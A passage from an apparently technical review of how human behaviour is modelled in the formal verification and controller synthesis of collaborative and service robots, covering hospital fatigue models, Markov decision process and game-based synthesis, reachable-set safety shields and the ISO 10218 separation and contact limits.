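In *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, published three years later, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023) compared their estimates with trials of a real robot and refined the fatigue model. The new version draws a rate from a normal distribution at the start of each spell of walking or resting, instead of giving each patient a fixed λ and μ. This represents differences between people with similar profiles, and the same person tiring faster on some occasions than on others.

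The robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, drove around a university building, but the people it served were simulated. Their movements came from scripts that the team had translated from the human model, and an operator could also make these people start or stop by pressing keys. The team did 337 runs, which took about 64 hours including recharging and resetting.

In one scenario, the robot led a healthy young person from an office to a cupboard. The table compares the predicted probability of success with the results of the 110 trials for several time limits.

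| Time limit | Predicted by the model | Found in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 75 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 0.950 ± 0.05 |
| 50 s | 0.812 ± 0.05 | 0.800 ± 0.07 |
| 40 s | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 0.500 ± 0.10 |
| 34 s | 0.239 ± 0.05 | 0.252 ± 0.08 |

The largest gap was 6.7 percentage points, at 40 seconds. In a second scenario, where a frail elderly person led the robot, the largest gap was about 1.4 points. In the third, where the battery was almost flat, the model predicted that the mission would never succeed, and all 107 trials failed.

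This is good evidence for the models of the robot and its battery, and for the software that turns the automata into working code, but very weak evidence for the human model. Lestingi and colleagues attribute the spread in completion times to people stopping at random, but the simulated people followed the same random rules in both columns of the table. If real patients stopped twice as often as the model assumes, the two columns would still agree. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that the human model matches reality, and leave experiments with real people for later.

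The team also used the model to improve plans. In one mission, the robot first took two patients to waiting rooms, then helped two doctors, and finally brought each patient to a doctor. The frailer patient's estimated peak fatigue was 0.60. When the robot collected that patient first, which gave the patient longer to rest before the second walk, the estimate fell to 0.38. This comparison depends less on exact parameters than a single probability does, because both plans use the same patient. A longer rest should still lower peak fatigue even if moderate errors in λ and μ make the 0.38 estimate wrong.

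### Adding mistakes to the hospital models

In 2023 the team added mistakes to the human models, using the same error phenotypes as the factory models. The new models cover six of the eight phenotypes the team considered. They leave out repetition, because a person who is already walking cannot start walking again, and replacement, because the models contain no alternative ways to do the same thing.

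Five additions to the automata produce these mistakes:

- A person ignores an instruction, with a fixed probability each time.
- A person starts or stops of their own accord, as in the earlier free-will model.
- A person takes so long over a task that the robot gives up on them. The limit is the expected duration plus an allowance.
- A person who should be moving or working cautiously near the robot returns to normal speed too soon. The probability of having done so after t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is a rate that the analyst sets.
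- A person has a medical emergency, which becomes more likely as they tire.

A designer gives each person one of nine profiles, such as "inattentive", "busy" or "inexperienced", instead of setting each probability separately. Each profile makes certain mistakes more or less likely than for a "normal" person. The team tested three hospital missions, changing one person's profile at a time and keeping everyone else normal.

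In the simplest mission, with one patient and one doctor, the probability of finishing within 700 seconds was about 80 per cent when both were normal. It fell to about 55 per cent with an inattentive patient and about 25 per cent with one in critical health. A busy doctor caused a drop of about 50 per cent. An inexperienced doctor made almost no difference, because the doctor walked ahead of the robot, and much faster, so rarely came close enough to need the cautious mode.

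The second mission had two patients and a limit of 1,500 seconds. With normal profiles, the probability of success was again about 80 per cent, but it was only slightly above 10 per cent if the frailer patient was in critical health. It dropped by about 70 per cent if the doctor who had to lead the robot was busy, but only to about 75 per cent if the busy doctor was the one waiting for a delivery.

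Inexperience mattered much more in the third mission, an emergency on a ward, where a professional worked with the robot at close range. It caused a drop of more than 70 per cent from a normal figure of about 90. Another professional in this mission raced the robot to fetch a medical kit, and that person's profile had almost no effect because the robot got there first if they were slow or distracted.

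The team had no data on which to base the probabilities behind the profiles, so it chose them arbitrarily. It argues that this has limited consequences because it aimed to show how mistakes affect the analysis, not to predict real success rates. This is reasonable for findings that follow from the structure of a mission rather than from the probabilities. For example, somebody fetches the medical kit no matter who reaches it first, and a doctor who never comes near the robot cannot break a rule about being near it.

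The argument is less convincing for comparisons between profiles. Critical health looks worse than inattention partly because of the numbers the team assigned to each, and the order might have reversed if emergencies had been half as likely and inattention twice as likely. Yet the team suggests that designers use the results to decide, for example, whether to monitor patients' health more closely or make the robot better at holding their attention. The "normal" figure of 80 per cent also depends on these choices. The team set the time limits so that people who made no mistakes would almost always succeed, so the mistakes assigned to normal people account for most of the remaining 20 per cent.

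Testing more values would show which conclusions hold when the numbers change. The team used only three levels for each mistake to save time, but the nine estimates for the simplest mission took just over an hour in total. A designer could vary the two or three most important numbers over a much wider range overnight.

### Learning the human model from recorded behaviour

Another way to improve a human model is to learn it from records of what people do. The team developed an algorithm for this called L\*_SHA, where SHA stands for stochastic hybrid automata. It extends L\*, an older algorithm that learns a finite automaton. In both, a "learner" builds a hypothesis about the system by asking a "teacher" questions. In L\*_SHA, the teacher is a program with access to the recorded sensor data, such as positions, fatigue, temperature and humidity.

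The program first divides each recording at events like a change in speed from zero to something higher, which means that the person has started to walk. The sequence of events is a *trace*, and each stretch between two events shows how fatigue changed during one activity. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. For each state in its hypothesis, the learner asks which of a given set of equations best fits the fatigue curve. The teacher compares the shapes of the curves and picks one.
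2. The learner asks whether the rates observed in that state, such as the values of λ, come from a distribution it has already found or a new one. The teacher answers with a statistical test that compares two samples.
3. The learner checks that every transition leads to a known state, and that no state has two transitions for the same event. If either check fails, it repairs the hypothesis.
4. The learner asks for a counterexample, which is a recorded trace that the hypothesis cannot reproduce. If there is one, a new round begins. If not, the algorithm stops.

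Suppose the original model has states only for standing and walking, but some recordings show people walking with a heavy load. Their fatigue follows the same equation as in ordinary walking, but with higher rates. If the statistical test detects the difference, the learner adds a separate state for walking with a load. If there are too few recordings to detect it, both activities stay in one state and the model underestimates how tired people with loads become.

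The team tested the algorithm on people who could also run, sit and carry loads. Replacing the original human model with the learned one made estimates of the probability of success 18.1 per cent more accurate on average, and estimates of fatigue 7.7 per cent more accurate. Learning the largest model took about 35 minutes. These people were also simulated, so the test shows that L\*_SHA can recover behaviour programmed into a simulator, but not how well it would work with real patients, whose fatigue is hard to measure and whose activities may not fit any of the equations supplied.

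Even with real recordings, the final step only guarantees that the model can reproduce the teacher's traces. Any unrecorded behaviour would still be missing, as with the 133 combined activities in the Care-O-bot study. The learned model can also be harder to analyse, because each new activity makes the automaton larger.

### Which numbers came from data?

The table traces the main numbers in the Milan models to their sources.

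| Parameter | Source |
|---|---|
| Shape of the fatigue and recovery curves | literature on ergonomics |
| Values of λ and μ in 2020 | set for each patient profile, with no dataset cited |
| Normal distribution of the rates in 2023 | literature, based on experiments with volunteers |
| Fatigue of the virtual people in the robot trials | estimated from public recordings of real muscle activity |
| Walking speed | chosen by the designer |
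| Free will and obedience | chosen by hand |
| Likelihood of each mistake | chosen by hand |
| Fatigue limits for stopping and restarting | chosen by hand |
| Robot's speed and acceleration | manufacturer's specification |
| Battery curves in 2023 | measured on the robot |

Lestingi and colleagues tested their model of the battery more thoroughly than their model of the patient. They recorded three full cycles of discharging and recharging, fitted a curve to them and checked it against a fourth, where the largest error was 0.54 per cent. They had no comparable test for the numbers that determine whether a person follows instructions, even though random stops were the main reason completion times varied in the robot trials.

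Where data are missing, a designer can start from the required result and work out how obedient patients would have to be. Suppose the robot can repeat an instruction twice, and the hospital wants 99 per cent of patients to have complied by the third attempt. If a patient ignores each instruction independently with probability q, then q³ must be at most 0.01, so q must be at most about 0.215 and patients must obey each instruction at least about 78.5 per cent of the time. The hospital could check this by observing real patients. By the same sample-size formula, 738 independent observations would give an estimate within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. They should come from 738 different patients, because repeated observations of a few people would not be independent. Some of those patients should also hear the instruction three times, to show whether people who ignore it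 once are more likely to ignore it again.

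## Can a safe controller be computed from a human model?

In most of the studies so far, engineers wrote the robot's controller and then checked it. In *controller synthesis*, the engineer instead supplies a property, a human model and a list of the robot's possible actions, and a program computes a controller that satisfies the property, if one exists.

Mistakes in the human model are also more serious in synthesis, because the model's assumptions help determine what the robot does. When engineers check a hand-written controller, a wrong assumption about people weakens the proof but doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

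The program can treat the person's choices as random, with a probability for each, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. Alternatively, it can treat the person as an opponent who may make any move the model allows, which makes the problem a game.

### The person as chance

In a Markov decision process, each action a in a state s can have a cost, c(s, a), and leads to each next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in every state. The lowest expected total cost from state s, V(s), satisfies

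V(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states. A common method starts with V = 0 everywhere and recalculates the right-hand side until the values stop changing. The best policy takes the action with the lowest total in each state. The person appears only in P, so someone who steps in front of the robot one time in ten has the same mathematical form as a gripper that drops a part one time in ten.

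### A mobile cobot in Sheffield

*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) applies synthesis to a workshop at the University of Sheffield Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre. A robot arm on a wheeled base carries a metal part between machines. The operator programs one of the machines, then watches the robot put the part into a tumbler for polishing and intervenes if this goes wrong.

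The team began with an activity diagram, a flow chart with one branch for the robot and another for the operator. They compared it with the floor plan and identified four hazards by hand: three of the robot's journeys and the tumbler task. They then added possible responses to each hazard, based on the operating modes in the cobot standards.

The next step was to turn the diagram into a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process with no choices left open, and write it for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. On each risky journey, a hazard occurs with a fixed probability. If it does, the robot stops, slows down or takes a detour, and the synthesis has to set the probability of each response. The table gives the scores for one journey.

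| Response | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Take a detour | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

A robot that stops half the time and slows down half the time has an average delay of 16.5 and an average risk of 1. Always taking the detour is better, because it has the same risk and a delay of only 15. A controller is *Pareto-optimal* if no other controller reduces delay without increasing risk, or reduces risk without increasing delay. To find such controllers, the team varied the response probabilities in steps of 0.2. PRISM analysed all 456,976 combinations in just under an hour on a laptop. Engineers can then pick the fastest controller that stays within their risk limit.

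The model represents the operator's unpredictability mainly through the four hazard probabilities, whose values the team assumed. Stefanakos and colleagues suggest that cameras or wearable sensors could supply real values. The paper's text uses p for the probability that no hazard occurs, but the published code uses it for the probability that one does. An engineer who followed the text and entered 0.9 for a fairly safe journey would get a model in which a hazard occurs on nine journeys in ten.

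The team tried one of the controllers on a digital twin, a detailed simulation that can exchange commands with the real robot. When the operator joined the robot at the tumbler, the controller ordered a stop, and it let the robot resume after the operator left. According to the log, the operator was at the tumbler 14 seconds before the stop order. The robot was idle during that time, so the run does not show how quickly the controller would stop a moving robot. The team left trials on the real machine for later.

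### A welding cell

The method grew out of earlier work on a stationary robot arm. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) models an unnamed British company's robot cell, which the University of Sheffield had replicated in a laboratory. An operator and the robot exchange parts across a workbench, and the robot takes each part to a spot welder. A light barrier detects arms reaching across the bench, and a laser range finder detects people approaching the welder.

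Their tool, YAP, represents each hazard as a small automaton with phases such as inactive, active, mitigated and accident. The engineers list possible responses, such as switching off the welder or limiting the arm's force, and YAP adds these to a model of the work. PRISM then searches the resulting Markov decision process for a policy. Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model, each with one more hazard or accident than the last. The largest had 21,965 states, and each synthesis took less than a minute.

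In the model, the operator has a 10 per cent chance of entering the cell while knowing that the robot and welder are active. The range finder fails to detect the entry 5 per cent of the time, and a hazard that the controller misses or handles too late leads to an accident 20 per cent of the time. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory and describe their probabilities as "best guesses".

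A less obvious problem with Gleirscher and Calinescu's use of a Markov decision process was that the optimiser settles every choice the model leaves open, including any left to the operator. If the goal is productivity, the optimiser can choose operator behaviour that suits that goal, and the resulting guarantee covers only an operator who behaves that way. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that their policies are safe only relative to these choices.

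Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, changed the model so that the controller and the other participants take turns, and any choice left to the operator is random. They compared the process with and without a safety controller, starting from states where a hazard was present. The average probability of returning to safety without an accident rose from 87 to 97 per cent with the controller. This average weights every hazardous state equally, however often it occurs, so it is not the accident rate for a working day. In the worst state, the probability was 63 per cent both with and without the controller.

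The study also compared different responses using the original form of the model. Risk here is a score based on weights the engineers set, not a probability of injury.

| Person at the workbench | Person inside the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| limit force | stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| limit force | limit force | 49.90 | 58 |
| limit force | adjust speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
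| no controller | no controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller is 39 per cent more productive than one that always stops. Limiting force at the workbench provides most of this gain with little added risk, raising productivity by 7.69 units and risk by 9. Going from there to the most productive controller adds another 6.67 units of productivity and 59 of risk.

### The second operator

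The team translated a synthesised controller into executable code. Because the pandemic had restricted access to the laboratory, they tested it on a digital twin of the cell, where it passed all 100 randomised tests. The team then added a second operator. One person reached across the workbench while the other walked up to the welder. The controller did not respond to the person at the welder, and the welder stayed on.

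The published code suggests why. The engineers had assumed a single operator, who could not be at the workbench and the welder at the same time. YAP therefore generated a condition for detecting someone near the welder that can be true only when the workbench hazard is inactive. A simple controller that stopped everything whenever the range finder detected a person would probably have protected the second operator. The assumption limited what the team had proved and also disabled a protection.

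Gleirscher and colleagues say that a second operator was not relevant to this process and that an extended risk assessment would normally cover the case. But their test shows the danger of reusing a synthesised controller in a workplace that differs from its model. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues write more generally in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* that synthesis relies critically on a valid environment model, although some simplification is inevitable.

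### The person as an opponent

In a game, the robot must satisfy the property whatever the person does. A program can check whether the robot can avoid bad states by working backwards from them. It marks the bad states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the person can force the game into a marked state in one step, until it finds no more. The robot has a safe strategy if the start state remains unmarked.

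In the earlier example with the unrestricted person, (moving, near) is bad, so the program also marks (moving, away) and returns a controller that never moves. If the engineer also requires the robot to finish a job, no controller exists.

Including time in the model allows less trivial solutions, because a person needs time to cross a room. *PuRSUE* (Bersani, Soldo and colleagues, 2020) presents a language for describing such situations and a program that translates them into *timed games*. A timed game consists of automata with clocks, and divides events into those the controller can choose and those it cannot. The tool Uppaal-TIGA then searches for a strategy.

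Bersani and colleagues' main example is a hospital robot that has to bring medicine to one of three doors of an emergency room within a time limit. A nurse inside can open the doors. A stretcher-bearer moves around the corridors and may close the doors, and the robot must not get in the way. They treat the robot and nurse as one team and the stretcher-bearer as the opponent.

A strategy specifies, for each possible run so far, whether to take an action or wait. It is *winning* if it achieves the goal whatever the opponent does. Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to reach a door and 3 to put down the medicine, and the stretcher-bearer needs at least 30 to get there. Going straight to that door is a winning strategy if the door is open and the time limit is at least 23 seconds. If the stretcher-bearer could arrive within 15 seconds, the robot might need to wait or choose another door.

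This guarantee needs no probabilities for the stretcher-bearer's actions, but it still depends on assumptions about people. It holds only if the stretcher-bearer moves no faster than the model's maximum speed, and the strategy may also rely on the nurse to open a door. If the nurse is busy with a patient, a winning strategy could fail.

If no winning strategy exists, then for every controller there is some behaviour of the opponent that defeats it. Checking a single hand-written controller cannot establish that every controller can be defeated. The robot may still usually succeed, because real people may never behave in the way that defeats it. The designer can extend the time limit, buy a faster robot or restrict what the person in the model can do.

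Bersani and colleagues tested their method on 13 scenarios involving catching a thief, sharing a work cell and collecting rubbish. Uppaal-TIGA found a controller for ten, mostly within seconds. Two had no winning strategy, and the tool ran out of memory on the other. The team also ran two of the controllers on a real robot, and the robot behaved as expected. Larger games could be much harder to solve. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) reports that deciding whether a strategy can reach a goal in a timed game is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the game.

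### An operator who gets tired

Both approaches appear in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) and a journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016). The human is an operator who steers a surveillance drone's camera and sometimes selects its route, while the drone does most of the flying. The operator is not at risk of a collision, and the goal of the synthesis is to find the best flight plan for that operator.

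In the Markov decision process, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability at each attempt to capture an image. In one typical setting, the image is good enough with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. Both probabilities are higher for a more proficient operator. After ten attempts the operator is tired, and both probabilities fall by 30 per cent. If an image is poor, the drone circles and the operator tries again. The combined model of operator and drone has about 60,000 states.

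In this setting, a fresh operator succeeds in 85 per cent of attempts on average and so needs about 1.18 attempts per image. A tired operator succeeds in 59.5 per cent and needs about 1.68. The extra half attempt adds half a circle, or five time units, to the drone's flight, whereas each section of road takes 60. This helps to explain why fatigue affected the results less than the operator's choice of route, especially when that route crossed a danger zone.

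Safer plans took longer. The drone needed about 400 time units to visit three places if it could enter danger zones 0.75 times on average, and at least 1,040 if it had to avoid them entirely. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and call their numbers "fictional", though they chose them to match general trends in research on human performance. The results therefore illustrate the method but do not predict how a real operator would perform.

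In Feng and colleagues' second model, the operator can choose roads freely, which turns the problem into a game. The operator could then send the drone round the same loop for ever, and no strategy would complete the mission. They avoided this by assuming that the operator leaves each choice of road to the drone with a fixed probability. This serves a similar purpose to a fairness assumption, but a team could estimate the probability from training records.

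Some related work on shared control, where a computer combines a person's commands with its own, uses recorded behaviour. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) took its human model from one participant's test runs, and gave the person's commands less weight where that model predicted a high chance of crashing. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) also altered its human model by various amounts and repeated the synthesis, which directly tests how much the result depends on the model.

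### What a wrong probability can do

Suppose a robot can stop or carry on whenever someone is near. Carrying on scores 10 points more than stopping, but a collision loses 1,000 points. If the probability of a collision is p, carrying on gains 10 − 1,000p points on average, so the robot should stop whenever p is above 0.01.

If engineers estimate p as 0.005, the synthesised controller carries on, with an expected gain of 5 units per encounter. If p is really 0.02, carrying on loses 10 units per encounter on average. Over 1,000 encounters, the engineers would expect 5 collisions but get about 20, whereas a robot that stopped each time would have none.

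An error causes a large loss only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold and the true value is far from the threshold. An estimate of 0.0001 for a true value of 0.005 is wrong by a factor of 50 but still leads to the right decision. An estimate of 0.009 for a true value of 0.011 leads to the wrong decision, but the loss is only 1 unit each time.

Small samples can easily produce such errors. Suppose engineers watch 200 encounters and count how often somebody moves in a way that would cause a collision if the robot carried on. If the true probability is 0.02, there is a 9 per cent chance that they will see this at most once and so estimate the probability at 0.005 or less.

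Gleirscher and colleagues argue that their results depend more on which activities are riskier than on exact numbers. This is also partly true of the mobile cobot. The hazard probability multiplies both the delay and the risk of every response to that hazard, so changing it does not affect which responses offer the best trade-offs. But it does affect whether a controller meets a risk limit. On the journey in the earlier table, a robot that always slows down has an expected risk of 0.4 if the hazard probability is 0.2. If the probability is actually 0.4, the expected risk is 0.8, so a controller that appeared to meet a limit of 0.5 would exceed it.

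### Intervals in place of single numbers

A *robust* model replaces each uncertain probability with a set of possible values, often an interval. The synthesis then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

V(s) = minₐ max_P [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The maximum is over all probabilities P that the intervals allow. For each action, the program assigns as much probability as it can to the next states with the highest cost. It then selects the action with the lowest worst-case cost.

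One collision-causing movement in 200 encounters gives an estimated probability of 0.005, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.0001 to 0.028. At the upper end, carrying on has an expected collision loss of 28 units, so a robust controller stops. Stopping is the right decision if the true probability is 0.02.

But if the true probability is 0.005, each stop loses 5 units. More data can reduce this loss. With 8 such movements in 1,600 encounters, the estimate is still 0.005 but the upper limit falls just below 0.01, so the robust controller can continue.

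Uncertainty in several parts of a model also makes a robust controller more cautious. For the earlier person who may be attentive or distracted, the controller must plan for the highest ten-step risk, 0.65. A model with twenty estimated probabilities also needs wider intervals. To be 95 per cent confident that all twenty intervals contain the true values, a simple rule is to use 99.75 per cent confidence for each. As the intervals widen towards 0 to 1, the modelled person becomes an opponent again, and synthesis may find only a controller that hardly moves the robot. By the inclusion rule, a guarantee for wide intervals also covers any narrower intervals inside them.

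Intervals cover uncertainty about the probabilities of behaviour that the model includes. They would not have helped the second operator in the welding cell, whom the model left out. They can also become outdated when a new controller changes how people act. Workers who learn that a robot always stops for them may step in front of it more often. Engineers would then need to measure the probabilities again with the new controller running, and repeat the synthesis if any fall outside the intervals.

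## Can a robot be kept safe without predicting what people intend?

The human models so far describe what people decide to do. Another approach models only how fast a body can move. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers only 20 cm in a tenth of a second, whether the worker is reaching for a part, waving at a colleague or tripping over a cable. If the robot can always stop before a person could reach it, engineers do not need to know where that person is going.

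The hospital game already limited the stretcher-bearer's speed in this way. Such a limit is still a model of human behaviour, but a very simple one. By the inclusion rule, a proof that uses it covers everyone who stays within the limit, however careless they are.

### How far can a hand get?

A *reachable set* contains every position a body part could occupy within a given time. Suppose a camera locates a hand to within 2 cm and the hand moves at no more than 2 m/s. After 0.3 seconds, the hand must be within 0.02 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.62 metres of its measured position. If the camera image is already 0.05 seconds old, the radius grows to 0.72 metres.

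A limit on acceleration can give a smaller set of possible hand positions if the software also knows how fast the hand is moving. A hand at rest that accelerates at up to 10 m/s² can move only 5 cm in the first tenth of a second, a quarter of what the speed limit allows. The two limits allow the same distance at 0.4 seconds, and after that the speed limit allows less.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) counts reachability analysis as a formal method in the broad sense, alongside model checking. A model checker searches all runs before the robot starts, while a robot using reachable sets can carry out a small proof many times a second as it works.

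### A proof before every step

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this idea for robot arms. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present a program called SARA shield, which checks each movement before the robot makes it. In its strictest form, which allows no contact with a moving robot, the program repeats four steps:

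1. It computes the next short piece of the movement the robot intends to make.
2. It adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to a stop along the same path.
3. It computes the space that each robot link and each part of the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped.
4. If no link can meet a body part, the robot makes the intended movement. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous round.

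Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds to complete its next movement and stop, and would travel 10 cm in that time. The hand from the earlier example could travel up to 62 cm, so together they could close a gap of up to 72 cm. The robot may therefore continue if the hand is 90 cm away but must brake if it is 70 cm away.

The robot starts at rest, and every movement it makes comes with a braking manoeuvre that has already passed the check. It therefore always has a safe way to stop. This holds however the robot chose its movement. Thumm and Althoff designed an earlier version for robots that learn by trial and error.

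The proof assumes that the robot follows its planned path closely, and that a tracking system measures the person's position with limited error and delay. It also assumes that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in the safety standard ISO 13855. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the same standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 12 cm further than the 2024 proof allows.

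### How much work can the robot still do?

To measure how much safety rules reduce a robot's work, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people each doing five tasks in the robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and solving a puzzle. This gave 30 recordings of three minutes each. The robot stood still during the recordings, and the team then simulated how it would have moved under different safety rules. The table shows the average share of its path that the robot completed, compared with a robot that ignored the person.

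| Safety rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that reachable sets allow | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as if it trapped the person | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, telling free contact from trapping | 92.6% |

The first and third rules both require the robot to stop before anyone can touch it, but the robot completed almost nine times as much of its path with reachable sets. The rest of the improvement comes from allowing gentle contact.

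People might behave differently beside a moving robot, so the team also ran the third and fifth rules on a real arm while a user did the tasks next to it. The robot completed 55.9 per cent of its path under the third rule and 93.7 per cent under the fifth, close to the simulated figures, which is good evidence about efficiency. The evidence that contact is safe comes from separate tests without people, in which the robot struck a force sensor and a pendulum and never exceeded the limits. In the sensor tests, the team told the program where the "body part" was, so those tests did not measure how well tracking would work.

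### The separation distance in the standards

Factories use a simpler version of the same idea, called *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot must always stay at least a distance S_p from the person:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm that approaches a person at 0.3 m/s, takes 0.08 seconds to react and another 0.15 seconds to stop. The person moves towards it at up to 0.8 m/s. The table shows the calculation for each term, assuming the robot brakes at a constant rate.

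| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | how far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 m |
| S_r | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 m |
| S_s | how far the robot moves while braking | 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ 2 | 0.023 m |
| C | how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | given | 0.080 m |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | given | 0.020 m |
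| Z_r | error in the robot's measured position | given | 0.020 m |

The total distance is 0.35 metres, and more than half of it comes from the person's movement. The study used a speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small, but this is half the standard's walking speed. At 1.6 m/s, the distance rises to 0.53 metres, and at 2 m/s to 0.63. A robot that relied on the 0.35-metre distance could therefore still be moving when somebody reached it at an ordinary walking pace.

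Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If S is the current distance, v_h the person's speed, T_r the reaction time, a the robot's braking rate and C now covers all the measurement errors, then

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

If a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the same robot may move at 1.42 m/s when they are 2 metres away, 0.71 m/s at 1 metre and 0.27 m/s at half a metre. It must stand still when the person is within 25 cm.

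Some controllers replace the fixed human speed with an estimate. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops, and relies on C to cover any error. A person who lunges forward from a standstill at 5 m/s² covers about 22 cm in 0.3 seconds. The controller's estimate would be no movement, so C has to cover the full 22 cm.

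### How hard may a robot touch someone?

A robot that must never touch people cannot share much work with them. The standards therefore also permit *power and force limiting*, which lets the robot touch a person if the force and pressure stay below the limits for that part of the body. SAFER-HRC's risk reduction measures are versions of these two methods.

Thumm and colleagues use the corresponding limits on energy. A robot of effective mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so each limit implies a maximum speed. The effective mass depends on the arm's posture and was 4.26 kg at the contact point in their pendulum test. The table lists the maximum speeds for four of the limits at that mass.

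| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against the chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt surface against the hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface against the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge that traps any part of the body | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The standards also have a simpler rule that treats contact below 0.25 m/s as acceptable. With this mass, that speed is slightly too fast for contact with the face and two and a half times the safe speed for a sharp edge that traps somebody. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the simple rule does not guarantee safety for every robot.

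Because trapping is more dangerous than a free impact, SARA shield uses reachable sets to tell the two apart. For example, a hand can get trapped against a table only if it could touch both the table and the robot, the gap between the table and the robot could become narrower than the hand, and the robot is moving towards the table. If any of these conditions fails, SARA shield applies the limit for free impacts.

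Some of the limits for free contact look inconsistent. A wedge may strike a free hand with up to 2 J, but a blunt surface may strike it with only up to 0.49 J. The blunt limits come from the standard and are based on pain, whereas the wedge limits come from skin injury experiments that used animal dew claws in place of human hands. A robot could therefore meet the wedge limit and still cause pain.

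The energy limits also assume that people do not cause a painful contact by their own movement. If somebody swings a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg into this robot at 1.6 m/s, the impact can release about 0.67 J even when the robot is standing still. This exceeds the 0.49 J limit, and no controller could prevent it. The assumption is hard to avoid, but it means that the proof does not cover "arbitrary human motion", the phrase used in the paper's introduction.

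A limit protects only the body parts that engineers check. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a peak energy of 0.295 J for a factory robot, safely below the limits for hands, arms and torso. The analysis covers the regions judged most exposed but omits the face, where that energy is nearly three times the limit. The first SAFER-HRC study found that a worker who leaned in to watch the robot could be hit in the face.

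### What did the 2025 standard take over?

ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, was a technical specification that supplemented the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the texts and found that the new edition treats its parts differently:

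- The separation-distance formulas are now in a binding annex.
- The limits for 29 places on the body keep their values, but the annex that contains them is only informative. The binding text refers to it, so engineers can hardly ignore it.
- The binding text requires engineers to measure contact forces and pressures, and an informative annex explains how.
- Engineers must now assess the risk of contact with the face and head specifically.

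The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the task, the tool and the workplace as well as the arm. It applies only to industry. Hartmann and colleagues list healthcare robots, service robots for the public and consumer products for the home among its exclusions, so the edition does not cover care robots such as the Care-O-bot.

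### What the guarantee costs

The most visible drawback is lost production. In a survey of German companies that install robots, 75 per cent of respondents said that safety standards limit what cobots can achieve (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*). A large protective zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep walking into it and stopping the robot. A small zone causes fewer stops but forces the robot to move slowly, because it has less room to brake.

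Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people went around two working factory cells over several shifts. They then replayed the paths against different zones and picked the one that would waste the least time. In one cell, this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 per cent on average, but the study covered only two cells, so other changes on the shop floor could explain part of the increase.

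This is a sensible way to combine data with worst-case assumptions. The recordings determine only which zone is most efficient. Within each zone, the formula still limits the robot's speed assuming that somebody could walk in at 1.6 m/s, so if people behave differently next month, the company will lose time but the robot will be just as safe.

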